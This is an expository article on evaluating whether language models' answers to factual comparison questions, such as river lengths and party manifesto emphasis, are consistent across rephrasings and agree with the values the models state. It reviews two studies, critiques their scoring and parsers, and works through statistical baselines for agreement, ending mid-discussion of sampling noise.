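# Consistency checks on language models' factual comparisons: order swaps, question direction, transitivity and agreement with recalled values

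## Comparison questions and the ways a model could answer them

A comparison question asks which of two named entities has the higher or lower value of a numerical attribute, such as a river's length or a city's population. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Rhine?" as an example of the questions it puts to language models. The Danube is about 2,850 km long and the Rhine about 1,230 km, so the right answer is the Danube. A model that answers "the Danube" may have retrieved both lengths and compared them, or it may have reached the answer in a quite different way. The answer alone does not show which.

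Evaluators use consistency checks to try to learn more about a model without examining its internals. They ask about the same fact in several forms and check whether the answers are consistent.

| Form | Question | Answer that fits "the Danube is longer" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Which river is longer, the Danube or the Rhine? | The Danube |
| Order swap | Which river is longer, the Rhine or the Danube? | The Danube |
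| Opposite direction | Which river is shorter, the Danube or the Rhine? | The Rhine |
| Yes or no | Is the Danube longer than the Rhine? | Yes |
| Third river | Which river is longer, the Nile or the Danube? The Nile or the Rhine? | If the Nile beats the Danube, it must also beat the Rhine |
| One river at a time | How many kilometers long is the Danube? And the Rhine? | Any two numbers, as long as the Danube's is larger |

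Lehmann and colleagues asked a model to compare each pair of entities twelve times. They used three wordings to ask for the larger entity and three to ask for the smaller, each with the names in both orders. They also asked for each entity's value separately, using three more wordings.

### Four accounts of the answer

Most people would assume the recall-then-compare account, in which the model internally retrieves a length for each river and answers by comparing the two. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, produced a clear case of this in a small transformer, the type of network that underlies most current language models. They invented 1,000 entities, gave each a random value on 20 attributes, and trained an eight-layer model on all of these single facts and some of the comparisons that follow from them. The training data held no comparisons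 for a tenth of the facts. The model fitted its training data early, but it needed much longer training before it could also compare the entities it had never seen in a comparison.

The team then read the network's intermediate states as if they were output words, and replaced single states with states from a run on a different input to see whether the answer changed. The lower layers retrieved both values in parallel, each at the position of its entity. The upper layers compared the values and selected the matching label, such as "older" or "younger".

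This was a toy model in an invented world. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 could not adequately compare entities whose attributes it knew. Capacity now looks like less of an obstacle. *Think Fast* (2026) measured how much 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, can do without writing out intermediate steps, and estimated that frontier models complete tasks of over three minutes with 50% reliability. Looking up two lengths and comparing them seems a smaller task, but the fact that a model can answer this way doesn't prove that it does.

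The comparing step can also go wrong by itself, so a model might recall two correct lengths and still put them in the wrong order. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examined how a model compares numbers supplied in the prompt. In that model, neurons in one layer each compare values within a limited range, and neurons in the next layer combine these comparisons to cover the whole range. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) describes a similarly piecemeal process for quantities with units.

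A stored ordering is information about which entity ranks higher, held without the values themselves. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer transformers on sets of 10, 15 or 20 items in a hidden order. The items had no values that a model could recall, and training covered only neighbouring pairs, such as items 3 and 4. At its best point in training, the model also ordered distant pairs that it had never seen. Its internal vectors for the items lay roughly along a line, and in the 15-item run an item's position on that line correlated with its true rank at 0.96.

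Singh's explanation takes a few lines of algebra. Give item i a score s_i, and let the model rank j above i whenever s_j − s_i is positive. Training on neighbours requires each item to beat the one below by some margin γ:

s_(i+1) − s_i ≥ γ

Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, favours the smallest vectors that satisfy this. Any part of a vector that points away from the line adds size without helping, so it shrinks to zero. Any gap wider than γ is wasteful too. For N items numbered from 0, what remains is an evenly spaced ladder centred on zero:

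s_i = γ (i − (N − 1)/2)

In the trained models, the items at the two ends sat somewhat further out than this, but the spacing still depends on rank and not on magnitude. If rivers were arranged this way, two neighbours whose lengths differ by 10 km would be as far apart as two whose lengths differ by 1,000 km.

*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) reports the same ability in a transformer that learned a chain of seven items from adjacent pairs. It is less clear whether large models keep such orderings for rivers or cities. Singh found lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from 2024, that tracked the order of the digits (correlation about 0.81) and, more weakly, of the months (0.41). He did not test whether the model uses them when it answers.

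A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer but is not the attribute being compared. Fame is an obvious example. Mount Everest is famous because it is the tallest mountain, so a model that always names the more famous of two mountains will often be right about height without using any heights. Lehmann and colleagues study two more cues. One is word association, where a model may choose a name because it often appears near words like "longest" in written text. The other is position, where a model tends to choose whichever entity the question mentions first, or whichever it mentions second. Position doesn't help identify the longer of two rivers unless the person who wrote the questions tended to put the longer one in the same place.

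Last, the model may have memorized a text that makes the same comparison. The Rhine is often described as the second-longest river in Central and Western Europe, after the Danube. A model that has memorized this description can answer that the Danube is longer without recalling either river's length. Analysis by Wang and colleagues suggests that their small model mostly memorized the training comparisons as separate facts before it learned to retrieve and compare values.

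A model could use different methods for different questions. It could remember a comparison of the Danube and the Rhine from an encyclopedia, recall values for two well-documented mountains, and rely on fame for two small towns.

### Why accuracy is not enough, and why facts make a good test

All four processes can give the same answer for the Danube and the Rhine, and asking more questions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the more famous river is also the longer one in 70 pairs out of 100. A model that goes by fame alone would score 70%, and so would a model that recalls every length but with enough error to put 30 pairs in the wrong order. The two models would fail on different pairs, and only the first would contradict its own stated lengths, but neither difference would show in their accuracy. Simpler factual questions have the same problem. *Fact Recall,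 Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) sorts models' completions of factual sentences into exact recall, heuristics (for instance, a guess based on a person's name) and guesswork, because a plausible completion can come from any of them.

Factual comparisons have some advantages for testing consistency over questions such as which of two summaries is better. They have a true answer, so an evaluator can tell whether consistent answers are right or wrong. The model can also state the value for each entity separately, and the evaluator can check the comparison against those values. Lehmann and colleagues did this and found that models often contradict their own numbers. This check has no obvious equivalent for summaries, because judgments of their quality aren't based on an agreed number.

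Factual attributes also make it easier to limit the role of memorized comparisons. Lehmann and colleagues used 999 rivers, which form 498,501 possible pairs, and they argue that most pairs drawn at random from sets like this are not directly compared anywhere on the Web. People often compare the Danube and the Rhine, so that pair is better as an illustration than as a test.

The correct answer to a comparison question is sometimes uncertain. A river's length depends on which points are taken as its source and mouth, and geographers still disagree about whether the Nile or the Amazon is longer. Social media followings, another attribute in the same study, change from week to week. The Danube and the Rhine differ by about 1,600 km, so the choice of definition doesn't affect which is longer, but when two values are close, a model's apparent error may be a difference of definition.

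### Four requirements on the answers

If a model's answers reflect one fixed set of values, they must satisfy four requirements. To state these exactly, let L(a, b) be the entity the model gives as its answer when asked which is larger, with a mentioned before b. Let S(a, b) be its answer when asked which is smaller, with the entities in the same order. Let v(a) be the recalled value, the number the model outputs when asked about a alone.

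Invariance to order swaps means that the order of the names makes no difference:

L(a, b) = L(b, a), and likewise S(a, b) = S(b, a)

Reversal with question direction means that the model names one entity as the larger and the other as the smaller:

S(a, b) ≠ L(a, b)

In the yes-or-no form, the same demand is that "Is a longer than b?" and "Is a shorter than b?" receive opposite answers.

Transitivity means that the answers contain no cycle, such as the Nile over the Danube, the Danube over the Rhine and the Rhine over the Nile:

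if L(a, b) = a and L(b, c) = b, then L(a, c) = a

Agreement with the value-implied order means that comparisons follow the numbers that the model itself states:

L(a, b) = a if v(a) > v(b), and L(a, b) = b if v(a) < v(b)

Ties need separate treatment because the last rule does not require either answer when two recalled values are equal, and a question that offers only two names does not allow the answer "the same". Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their invented world by adding a third label for equal values.

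Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, study three of these requirements, two of them under other names. They call invariance to order swaps "commutativity" and reversal "negation invariance", and they keep the word transitivity. They turn each into a score from 0 to 1. For commutativity it is the share of pairs on which the judgment survives the swap:

s_comm = (2 / (n(n − 1))) × (number of pairs with L(a, b) = L(b, a))

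where n is the number of items and n(n − 1)/2 the number of pairs. Their own tests concern the coherence of summaries, the relevance of documents and the order of events. That is why they have no counterpart to agreement with recalled values.

If a model's recalled values are fixed and distinct, and every comparison in every form follows them, then the other three requirements also hold, because numbers are ordered. A model can meet those three without agreeing with its recalled values. For example, a model that ranked all rivers strictly by fame would pass the tests for swaps, direction and cycles, and would fail only the comparison with its own stated lengths.

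A model can pass all four consistency checks with false answers. For example, if it gives the Danube's length as 1,000 km and the Rhine's as 1,230 km, and then says the Rhine is longer, its answers are consistent even though it is wrong about the Danube.

### From probabilities to answers

So far "the answer" has been a single name. What a language model computes is a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The standard account is that of Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*. The network assigns each token a score u, its logit, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

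p(token) = exp(u_token) / (sum of exp(u) over all tokens)

An evaluator can compare the probabilities a model assigns to "Danube" and "Rhine" without having it generate an answer. If a name takes several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it.

The natural measure of how strongly a model leans towards one of two single-token answers is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The sum in the softmax formula cancels, which leaves the difference between two logits:

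log-odds = ln(p(Danube) / p(Rhine)) = u(Danube) − u(Rhine)

Log-odds of zero mean that the two names are equally likely. If "Danube" has probability 0.6 and "Rhine" 0.3, the log-odds are ln 2, or about 0.69. The log-odds also show effects that don't change the answer. For example, an order swap that moves them from 3 to 1 leaves "Danube" as the more likely name, but by a much smaller margin.

A language model needs a rule for choosing tokens from its probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same model and prompt give the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. The temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. The system divides every logit by τ before it applies softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with four tokens, the most probable token has a probability of 0.44 when τ is 1, 0.59 when τ is 0.5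 and 0.95 when τ is 0.1. As τ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

The temperature τ divides the log-odds between two competing answers. If the log-odds favour the Danube by 0.5, it gets 62% of the draws between the two names at τ = 1, 73% at τ = 0.5 and over 99% at τ = 0.1. A model that samples its answers can therefore contradict itself when asked the same question twice. Lehmann and colleagues used greedy decoding unless they state otherwise, so the contradictions they report do not come from random sampling.

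The way to ask a comparison question also depends on whether the model is a base model or an instruction-tuned one. A base model has only been trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses, usually followed by stages that reward the responses people prefer and correct solutions to problems with checkable answers. A base model may not answer a question at all. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced another request of the same kind. An evaluator therefore does better to give a base model text that the answer would naturally continue, such as "Of the Danube and the Rhine, the longer river is the", and compare the probabilities of the two names. An instruction-tuned model can be given the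 question as it stands, along with a request to reply with the name only. Without that request, it may first reason in writing, which is called a chain of thought, and state both lengths before it answers.

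## Checking comparisons against the values the model states

Three of the four requirements check comparison answers against each other. The fourth, agreement with recalled values, also needs the value the model states for each entity separately. If a model compares entities by recalling their values, its answer should match those values even when they are wrong, so incorrect values are as informative for this check as correct ones.

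### The procedure and three measures

The check takes four steps.

1. Ask for each entity's value in a conversation of its own ("How many kilometers long is the Danube?") and extract one number from the reply.
2. Put the two entities of each pair in order by these numbers. This is the value-implied order.
3. Ask the comparison question in a fresh conversation, so that the model cannot read the numbers off its own earlier replies.
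4. Count how many comparison answers match the value-implied order.

When the question asks for the shorter river, the evaluator counts the other river as the model's choice of the longer one.

An evaluator who also knows the true values can calculate three measures, each of them a share of the same comparison questions:

pairwise accuracy (a) = share in which the comparison answer matches the true order

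numerical accuracy (n) = share in which the value-implied order matches the true order

agreement rate (A) = share in which the comparison answer matches the value-implied order

Suppose a model gives 2,850 km for the Danube and 1,100 km for the Rhine, and then names the Danube as the longer river in nine of twelve versions of the question. Its pairwise accuracy and agreement rate are both 9/12. Its numerical accuracy is 12/12, because the two numbers are in the right order even though the Rhine's is 130 km too low. If the model had given 1,000 km for the Danube and the same comparison answers, numerical accuracy would drop to 0/12 and agreement to 3/12.

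Numerical accuracy therefore measures order and not closeness. A model that halved every river's length would score 100%. For closeness, Lehmann and colleagues use a percentage error that divides the distance between the stated value v and the true value t by their average:

error = |v − t| / ((v + t) / 2)

The error ranges from 0 for a perfect value to 2 for the worst. Giving the Rhine's length as 1,100 km produces an error of 0.11, and giving half the true length produces an error of 0.67. In the experiment, larger models tended to have smaller errors, and all models did best on atomic numbers and worst on social media follower counts.

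### Ten attributes and ten models

In a paper from a March 2026 computational linguistics conference, Lehmann and colleagues took their true values from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. They used the atomic numbers of 118 elements, the populations of 196 countries and the Scoville ratings (a measure of spiciness) of 45 peppers. The other seven attributes had between 997 and 1,000 entities each: building heights, city populations, mountain elevations, people's social media followings, river lengths, stadium capacities and university enrollments. They chose the entities with the most page views, so even the less familiar ones were not completely unknown.

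To mix easy and hard pairs, the team sorted the entities of each type by true value, split the list in half, and paired each entity with one random partner from each half. For the elements, this makes 236 pairs and, with twelve prompts per pair, 2,832 comparison answers from each model. Two partners chosen this way are on average about as far from the entity as two chosen from the whole list, so a typical pair of rivers was more than 300 places apart in a ranking of 999.

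The ten models were open and released between 2023 and 2025: Llama3 (1 and 8 billion parameters), OLMo2 (1, 7 and 32 billion), Qwen3 (1.7, 8 and 32 billion) and Mistral (7 and 24 billion). Every conversation began with an instruction to answer as briefly as possible, and the models did not write out any reasoning before answering.

Numerical accuracy was consistently and substantially higher than pairwise accuracy, so ordering each pair by the models' own stated values would have given more correct answers than asking them to compare directly. The smallest models barely beat chance in direct comparison. Pairwise accuracy rose with model size, but numerical accuracy did not always rise. The values from Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B ordered pairs more accurately than those from much bigger models, but these two models were less accurate in direct comparison. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that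 the larger models' advantage in direct comparison comes from something other than more accurate knowledge.

They plot the three measures as bars without giving the figures, but agreement can be roughly estimated from one of their appendices. A simple predictor that used only surface cues, such as fame and position, correctly predicted 59% of Llama3-1B's choices and 60% of OLMo2-1B's. For the smallest models, it predicted choices better than the models' own values did, so the agreement rates of these two must have been below about 60%. For models of 24 and 32 billion parameters, the predictor reached 64% or 65%, but the values predicted choices better, which suggests agreement somewhat above that level.

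Another appendix gives the share of replies from which the team could extract no usable answer, averaged over the attributes.

| Model | No usable value | No usable comparison | Either | Either, worst attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-1B | 3.7% | 2.1% | 5.8% | 19.3% |
| OLMo2-1B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
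| OLMo2-7B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 11.4% | 0.0% | 11.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| OLMo2-32B | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

These rates matter because the team dropped every case without a valid answer. The two models with surprisingly good values, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, also have the highest failure rates. Llama3-8B gave no usable value in 11.4% of all cases and in nearly half of the cases for one attribute. If it mostly failed on entities it knew little about, its remaining cases were easier than those of a model that always guessed. Its values may then look better than those of a 32-billion-parameter model without being better. But Mistral-7B rarely failed to give a value, so the finding that its values are good is more reliable. The dropped cases matter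 less when a model's values are judged against its own comparisons, because both measures use the same remaining cases.

### Whether the contest was fair

The claim that models contain more accurate information than they use depends on scoring their comparisons and their stated values in the same way, which Lehmann and colleagues did not quite do.

Of the three replies they collected about each entity's value, they kept the one with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity is a standard measure of how unlikely a text is under the model's own probabilities. For a reply of T tokens it is

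perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × (sum of ln p(token) over the reply))

and a low figure means that the model was confident. The value in the contest was therefore the model's most confident one out of three, while every one of the twelve comparison answers counted, confident or not.

This can make a large difference. For example, a model's log-odds might lean towards the longer river by 0.5 and towards whichever river comes first by 1. The log-odds for the longer river are then 1.5 when it comes first, so the model answers correctly, and −0.5 when it comes second, so the model answers wrongly. Scored over both orders, the model gets 50% on this pair, but it would get 100% if the evaluator kept only the more confident answer, as with the values. Lehmann and colleagues found strong position effects in most of their models, so such cases were probably common.

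Counting all twelve answers is still reasonable, because a person who asks a question once gets one answer and not the best of several, but the same is true of a person who asks for a value. A fairer test would either score every value prompt or choose one comparison answer by confidence. Half of the comparison prompts also asked for the smaller entity, and most of the models did worse on these. The value questions had no equivalent set of harder prompts.

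The method for reading values also made them look more accurate. When a model wrote several numbers, such as a year followed by a population or one length in two units, the parser (the program that extracts an answer from the reply) kept the number closest to the true value. Suppose one river is 250 km long and another 330 km, and a model gives "200 to 350 km" for both. The parser records 200 km for the first and 350 km for the second. The value-implied order is now correct, although the model gave the same reply for both rivers and the difference came entirely from the answer key. This also distorts the agreement measure, because any correct comparison of the two rivers now counts as consistent with the model's "knowledge".

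Replies with several numbers were perhaps uncommon, since the model was told to be brief, but the failure rates do not count them. An evaluator can avoid the problem without consulting the correct values by discarding years, converting units and replacing each range with its midpoint. Asking for a single number is simpler still, and the team did this in two of its three prompts about social media followings.

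The city questions had a fault that worked in the opposite direction. All three value prompts asked for the population including the metropolitan area, whereas the comparison prompts asked only which city had the larger population. San Antonio has about 1.4 million residents within its city limits and Boston about 0.7 million, but with their metropolitan areas included, Boston has about 4.9 million and San Antonio about 2.6 million. A model that knows all four figures could correctly give Boston the higher number and correctly name San Antonio as the larger city, and the check would record a contradiction. The true values in the dataset seem to be for the cities proper, since Palermo's is about 674,000. If so, the metropolitan wording also lowered the models' numerical accuracy somewhat. The country prompts have a milder mismatch, since the value questions specify 2023 and the comparisons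 give no year.

Two features of the design thus favoured the values on all ten attributes, and a clear mismatch of definitions worked against them on one. The advantage of values over comparisons may well be real, but its size is doubtful. It is much less doubtful that the models contradict themselves, because when a model changes its answer after an order swap, one of the two answers must contradict the order implied by the values, whatever numbers the evaluator picks, as long as they differ.

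### How much agreement to expect without a link

An agreement rate of 70% may sound like evidence that a model uses its values when it compares. But two unrelated processes also agree quite often if both are usually right. On a question with two possible answers, the comparison and the value-implied order match when both are right and when both are wrong. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in the other no more or less likely, the first of these happens with probability an and the second with probability (1 − a)(1 − n). The expected agreement is

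E = an + (1 − a)(1 − n)

With a pairwise accuracy of 0.70 and a numerical accuracy of 0.85, this gives

E = 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.595 + 0.045 = 0.64

So a model with these accuracies would give comparisons that match its values on 64% of questions even if the two were independent. The accuracies also limit the agreement rate. It cannot exceed 1 − |a − n|, here 0.85, because if the values are right more often than the comparisons, the two must disagree on some questions. It cannot fall below |a + n − 1|, here 0.55. An observed rate of 0.70 is therefore only 0.06 above the independence baseline, and the most it could be above it is 0.21.

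Raw agreement rates from different tests are hard to compare for the same reason. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem in a related setting, where it measures agreement between what a model generates and how it later evaluates the same material. Across ten models and 3,951 test cases, it rescales each test so that 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual formula for such a scale is (A − E)/(1 − E), where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, this turns 0.70 into 0.17. The highest possible agreement, 0.85, becomes only 0.58, so a score below 1 may reflect a difference between the two accuracies rather than a failure to use the values.

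The independence baseline is itself too low when pairs vary in difficulty. Two rivers that differ by 2,000 km are easy to order by almost any method, and two that differ by 20 km are hard for all of them. Suppose half of the pairs are easy, with a = 0.90 and n = 1.00, and half are hard, with a = 0.50 and n = 0.70. The averages are 0.70 and 0.85, as before. Let the errors be fully independent within each half. Expected agreement is then 0.90 on the easy pairs and 0.50 on the hard ones:

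easy: 0.90 × 1.00 + 0.10 × 0.00 = 0.90

hard: 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.50

The average is 0.70. Agreement has risen by six points without any shared mechanism, simply because both methods succeed on the same easy pairs. In general, if a_i and n_i are the two accuracies on pairs of difficulty i,

A = an + (1 − a)(1 − n) + 2 × (average of a_i n_i − an)

The term in the last brackets is the covariance of the two accuracies across levels of difficulty. It is positive whenever pairs that are easier for one method tend to be easier for the other. In the example it is 0.625 − 0.595 = 0.03, and doubling it gives the six points.

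The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 pairs in the two examples and in the case with the highest agreement possible given the accuracies.

| | Independent errors | Easy and hard pairs mixed | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 595 | 625 | 700 |
| Only the values right | 255 | 225 | 150 |
| Only the comparison right | 105 | 75 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 75 | 150 |
| Agreement rate | 64% | 70% | 85% |

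The 150 pairs on which the recalled values are in the wrong order are the most useful. A model that compares its recalled values without making mistakes in the comparison must get all 150 wrong. If its comparison errors are independent of its recall errors, it gets 45 wrong, at its ordinary error rate of 30%. The mixture of easy and hard pairs raises this number to 75.

Lehmann and colleagues chose pairs that vary in difficulty, and they judge agreement against their cue-based predictor rather than a baseline of this kind. Difficulty has a similar effect when language models judge the quality of texts. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a model's inconsistency and its disagreement with human judges, which researchers usually treat as separate problems, both depend on the gap between the two items.

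An evaluator can reduce the problem by grouping pairs into narrow bands by the true gap, calculating the baseline in each band, and then averaging. Grouping by how well known the entities are would also help, because a model may have better values and better comparisons for famous rivers. Agreement above this baseline could still have a cause other than the model comparing its values. If a model overestimates the lengths of famous rivers and also tends to name the more famous river as the longer one, its values and comparisons will be wrong on many of the same pairs, even if it never compares two lengths. Random variation in recall has the opposite effect, lowering agreement even in a model that always compares its values.

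### When two recalled values are equal

Models often give round numbers, and a model may well give 100 km as the length of several small rivers. When two stated values tie, an evaluator can drop the pair, count any comparison as a match, or count any definite answer as a contradiction, and the choice affects the agreement rate.

The problem is worst on coarse scales. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had the August 2025 version of GPT-5 compare pairs of responses that had also been scored separately from 0 to 100. The scores took only about 20 different values, and two responses tied 67% of the time. When GPT-5 compared two responses directly, it almost always chose one of them, even though it was allowed to answer "tie".

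*TrustJudge* (2025) defines inconsistency between scores and direct comparisons, and it counts a pair as inconsistent if the model gives both items the same score but then prefers one of them. At the tie rate of the GPT-5 scores, this rule would find contradictions in roughly two-thirds of pairs from ties alone, even if no order were reversed. An evaluator who dropped the ties would be left with the other third and might find few contradictions. The strict rule makes some sense for quality scores, since a judge that has a preference ought to be able to express it in the scores. For river lengths, two equal round numbers are more likely to mean that the model's estimates are rough.

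### An order without the values: party positions

Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, ran the same kind of check on the share of a political party's election manifesto devoted to an issue, which hardly ever appears in text as a number. The true values come from the Manifesto Project, whose trained coders divide manifestos into short statements and assign each one to a policy category. The percentage of statements in each category measures how much a party wrote about an issue, not which side it took.

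The study covers four parties from Japan's 2021 election and four from South Korea's 2020 election, on ten issues such as environmental protection, the military and the welfare state. It divides the percentages into four levels of emphasis: below 1%, from 1% to 5%, from 5% to 10%, and 10% or more. The study put 100 questions to each of seven models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025: Command-A, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Mistral Large, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In 80 questions, the model had to rate one party's emphasis on one issue as "a core priority, a moderate focus, a minor mention, or not really addressed". In the other 20, it had to compare a country's four parties and name those that emphasised an issue most and least. Each question was asked in a separate conversation.

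Attia and Chudziak left one issue, "Economic Goals", out of their main results. The Manifesto Project uses this category only for general statements that fit no more specific category, so a party with a detailed economic program scores low on it. The models confidently called economic goals a core priority for such parties. As with metropolitan populations, the same words referred to different quantities in the question and the answer key.

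The models were much better at ordering parties than at placing them.

| Task | Models | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party at the exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The last column gives the baseline, which is the score from always giving the single most successful answer. For exact placement, that answer is "not a stated priority". The models' score of 58.1% is more than twice its baseline, while their score of 58.8% is well below its baseline. On the six issues where the parties differ, the models named the party with the most emphasis in 69.6% of cases and placed parties correctly in 21.9%.

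Part of the poor placement score comes from refusals. The models were instructed to admit uncertainty, but a reply of "unknown" counted as not correct. Claude Sonnet declined 54.2% of the placement questions and was exactly right on 20.8%, which is about 45% of those it answered. That is above the 37.9% baseline, although the baseline for those questions alone could differ. Across all seven models, leaving out refusals raises exact placement only to about 26%, so placement is still poor overall.

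Most of the wrong placements were too high. The models called an issue a moderate or core priority in 72.2% of cases, but the coded figures supported this in 33.7%. An error that moves every party up by a similar amount leaves their order intact. Attia and Chudziak tested this by ranking the parties by the levels the models had given them. In the 36 cases where these levels put one party alone at the top, it was the right party 52.8% of the time. Direct comparison was right 60.0% of the time on the same cases, and the levels themselves were right only 24.3% of the time. The difference between 52.8% and 60.0% could easily be due to chance, but 36 cases are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either method.

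Agreement between the models' comparisons and their own placements was high. The party that a model named as having the most emphasis was also at the top of that model's placements in 86.2% of cases (95% confidence interval 77.0% to 92.1%), and the party it named as having the least emphasis was at the bottom in 77.5% (67.2% to 85.3%). Both figures come from 80 cases in which the placements put at least two parties at different levels. Agreement did not differ significantly between models.

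The formula an + (1 − a)(1 − n) does not apply here, because there are four possible answers and two wrong answers need not match. Ties also raise the match rate, because when a model's placements put two parties level at the top, either one counts as a match. Only 36 cases had a single top party, so most of the 80 probably involved such a tie. A random choice among four parties would match 25% of the time with one top party, 50% with two and 75% with three. Over the 80 cases, this comes to between 39% and 53%. The observed 86.2% is still far above that range, though the margin is a good deal smaller than it would be over a 25% baseline.

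In a further test, the prompt began with the correct levels of all four parties. Exact placement rose to 95.6%, and agreement rose to 96.8% for the party with the most emphasis and 96.9% for the one with the least. Attia and Chudziak ran nine statistical tests and corrected for their number, since some may look significant by chance. Only the improvement for the least emphasis remained significant after the correction. The number of cases also fell, from 80 to 63 and 64, so the rates before and after are not based on quite the same questions.

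This test shows that the models can use the four labels when given them, but it doesn't show that they had no idea of the quantities. The placement question offered only words, without percentages, and a reader who knew that a party gave 4% of its manifesto to the environment might reasonably call that "a moderate focus", where the answer key has "minor". Attia and Chudziak acknowledge that a model could hold a belief about emphasis and fail to map it onto the scale. Giving the models the raw percentages instead of the labels would have tested this more directly.

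### Twenty-eight points from reading the answers

Attia and Chudziak asked the models to answer as usual and end with a line in a fixed format that named the chosen party. They also ran the comparison questions without this line and used a common method to find the answer in the text, in which a program looked for a phrase such as "the most" and took the nearest party name.

With this method, agreement was 58.0% rather than 86.2% on the party with the most emphasis, and 64.0% rather than 77.5% on the party with the least, though the second difference was not statistically significant. In 24.6% of the replies, the program named the same party as having both the most and the least emphasis, which is impossible. Placement accuracy was similar in the two runs (20.7% and 22.4%), so the models themselves were probably answering much as before.

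The prompts that contained the correct levels can be used to estimate the program's errors, because their right answers are known in advance. The fixed line recovered the right answer 95.6% of the time and the search through the text 72.3%, so the search missed about a quarter of the answers that the fixed line would have found. If it missed the same share of the ordinary comparison answers, an agreement rate of 86.2% would fall to about 65%, apart from accidental matches, and most of the apparent self-contradiction would come from the program.

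The parser of Lehmann and colleagues could raise agreement by choosing the number nearest the truth, while this parser lowered it by misreading names. The agreement rate does not reveal either error, but an evaluator can detect both by reading a sample of replies or by running the parser on questions whose answers are in the prompt.

### Values a model doesn't use, and orders without values

The two experiments seem to show opposite failures. In the one by Lehmann and colleagues, the values the models stated were accurate enough to order the pairs, and would have ordered them better than the direct comparisons did. The models apparently had the numbers but often didn't use them to compare. In the experiment on political parties, the stated values were mostly wrong, but the order they implied was about as accurate as the direct comparisons. Attia and Chudziak suggest that these models have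 learned the order but not the values.

They attribute the difference to what people write down. Encyclopedias and maps give the length of a river as a number, so a model can learn it and then fail to use it. Hardly anyone writes that a party gave 7% of its manifesto to welfare, but many people write that it cares more about welfare than its rivals do. A model trained on such text can learn the ranking directly, much as Singh's small transformers learned the order of items that had no values.

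If this is right, a model that holds the values should compare better when something makes it use them. The Qwen3 models in the river experiment did become more accurate and consistent when they could reason before answering. A model that lacks the values, by contrast, should improve only if the prompt supplies them. When Attia and Chudziak supplied them, placement improved greatly, but they did not test whether longer reasoning would also have helped. The two studies also used different models and questions, so the kind of attribute may not be the whole explanation.

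The party results also make a high agreement rate harder to interpret. A model that has learned only the order of the parties, and has to state a level for each, will probably give levels that fit that order. Its values and comparisons will then agree because it derived the values from the order, not because it recalled the values and compared them. The same could happen with obscure rivers, where a model that has learned only roughly which of two is bigger may produce lengths that fit.

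## How much disagreement random variation alone produces

The agreement rate treats a recalled value as one fixed number, but a model may give a river's length as 1,000 km in one conversation and 1,150 km in the next. Each reply is then one draw from a distribution of values. Even a model that always compares two rivers by recalling their lengths will sometimes contradict the lengths it states when asked separately, because it may recall different values on the two occasions. An evaluator needs to know how often this should happen before treating contradictions as evidence of a shortcut.

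### Sampling noise, wording effects and stable error

Suppose an evaluator asks for a river's length in several wordings and samples several replies to each. On a log scale, where a 10% error has the same size for a short river as for a long one, each reply is a sum of four terms:

ln(stated value) = ln(true value) + stable error + wording effect + sampling noise

The stable error is the same in every reply about that river. The wording effect is the same in every reply to a given wording, and the sampling noise changes from reply to reply.

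Stable error doesn't cause disagreement. If a model's replies for the length of a 1,000 km river centre on 1,300 km, it will usually also say that river is longer than one of 1,200 km, so its comparison and its recalled values are wrong but agree. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (2025), found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, made consistent mistakes across different phrasings and languages. But substantially different prompts that relied on the same information often gave inconsistent results. A question about a value and a question comparing two values may well differ that much.

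Averaging reduces the other two terms at different rates. With W wordings and K replies to each, the variance of the average is

σ_wording² / W + σ_sampling² / (W × K)

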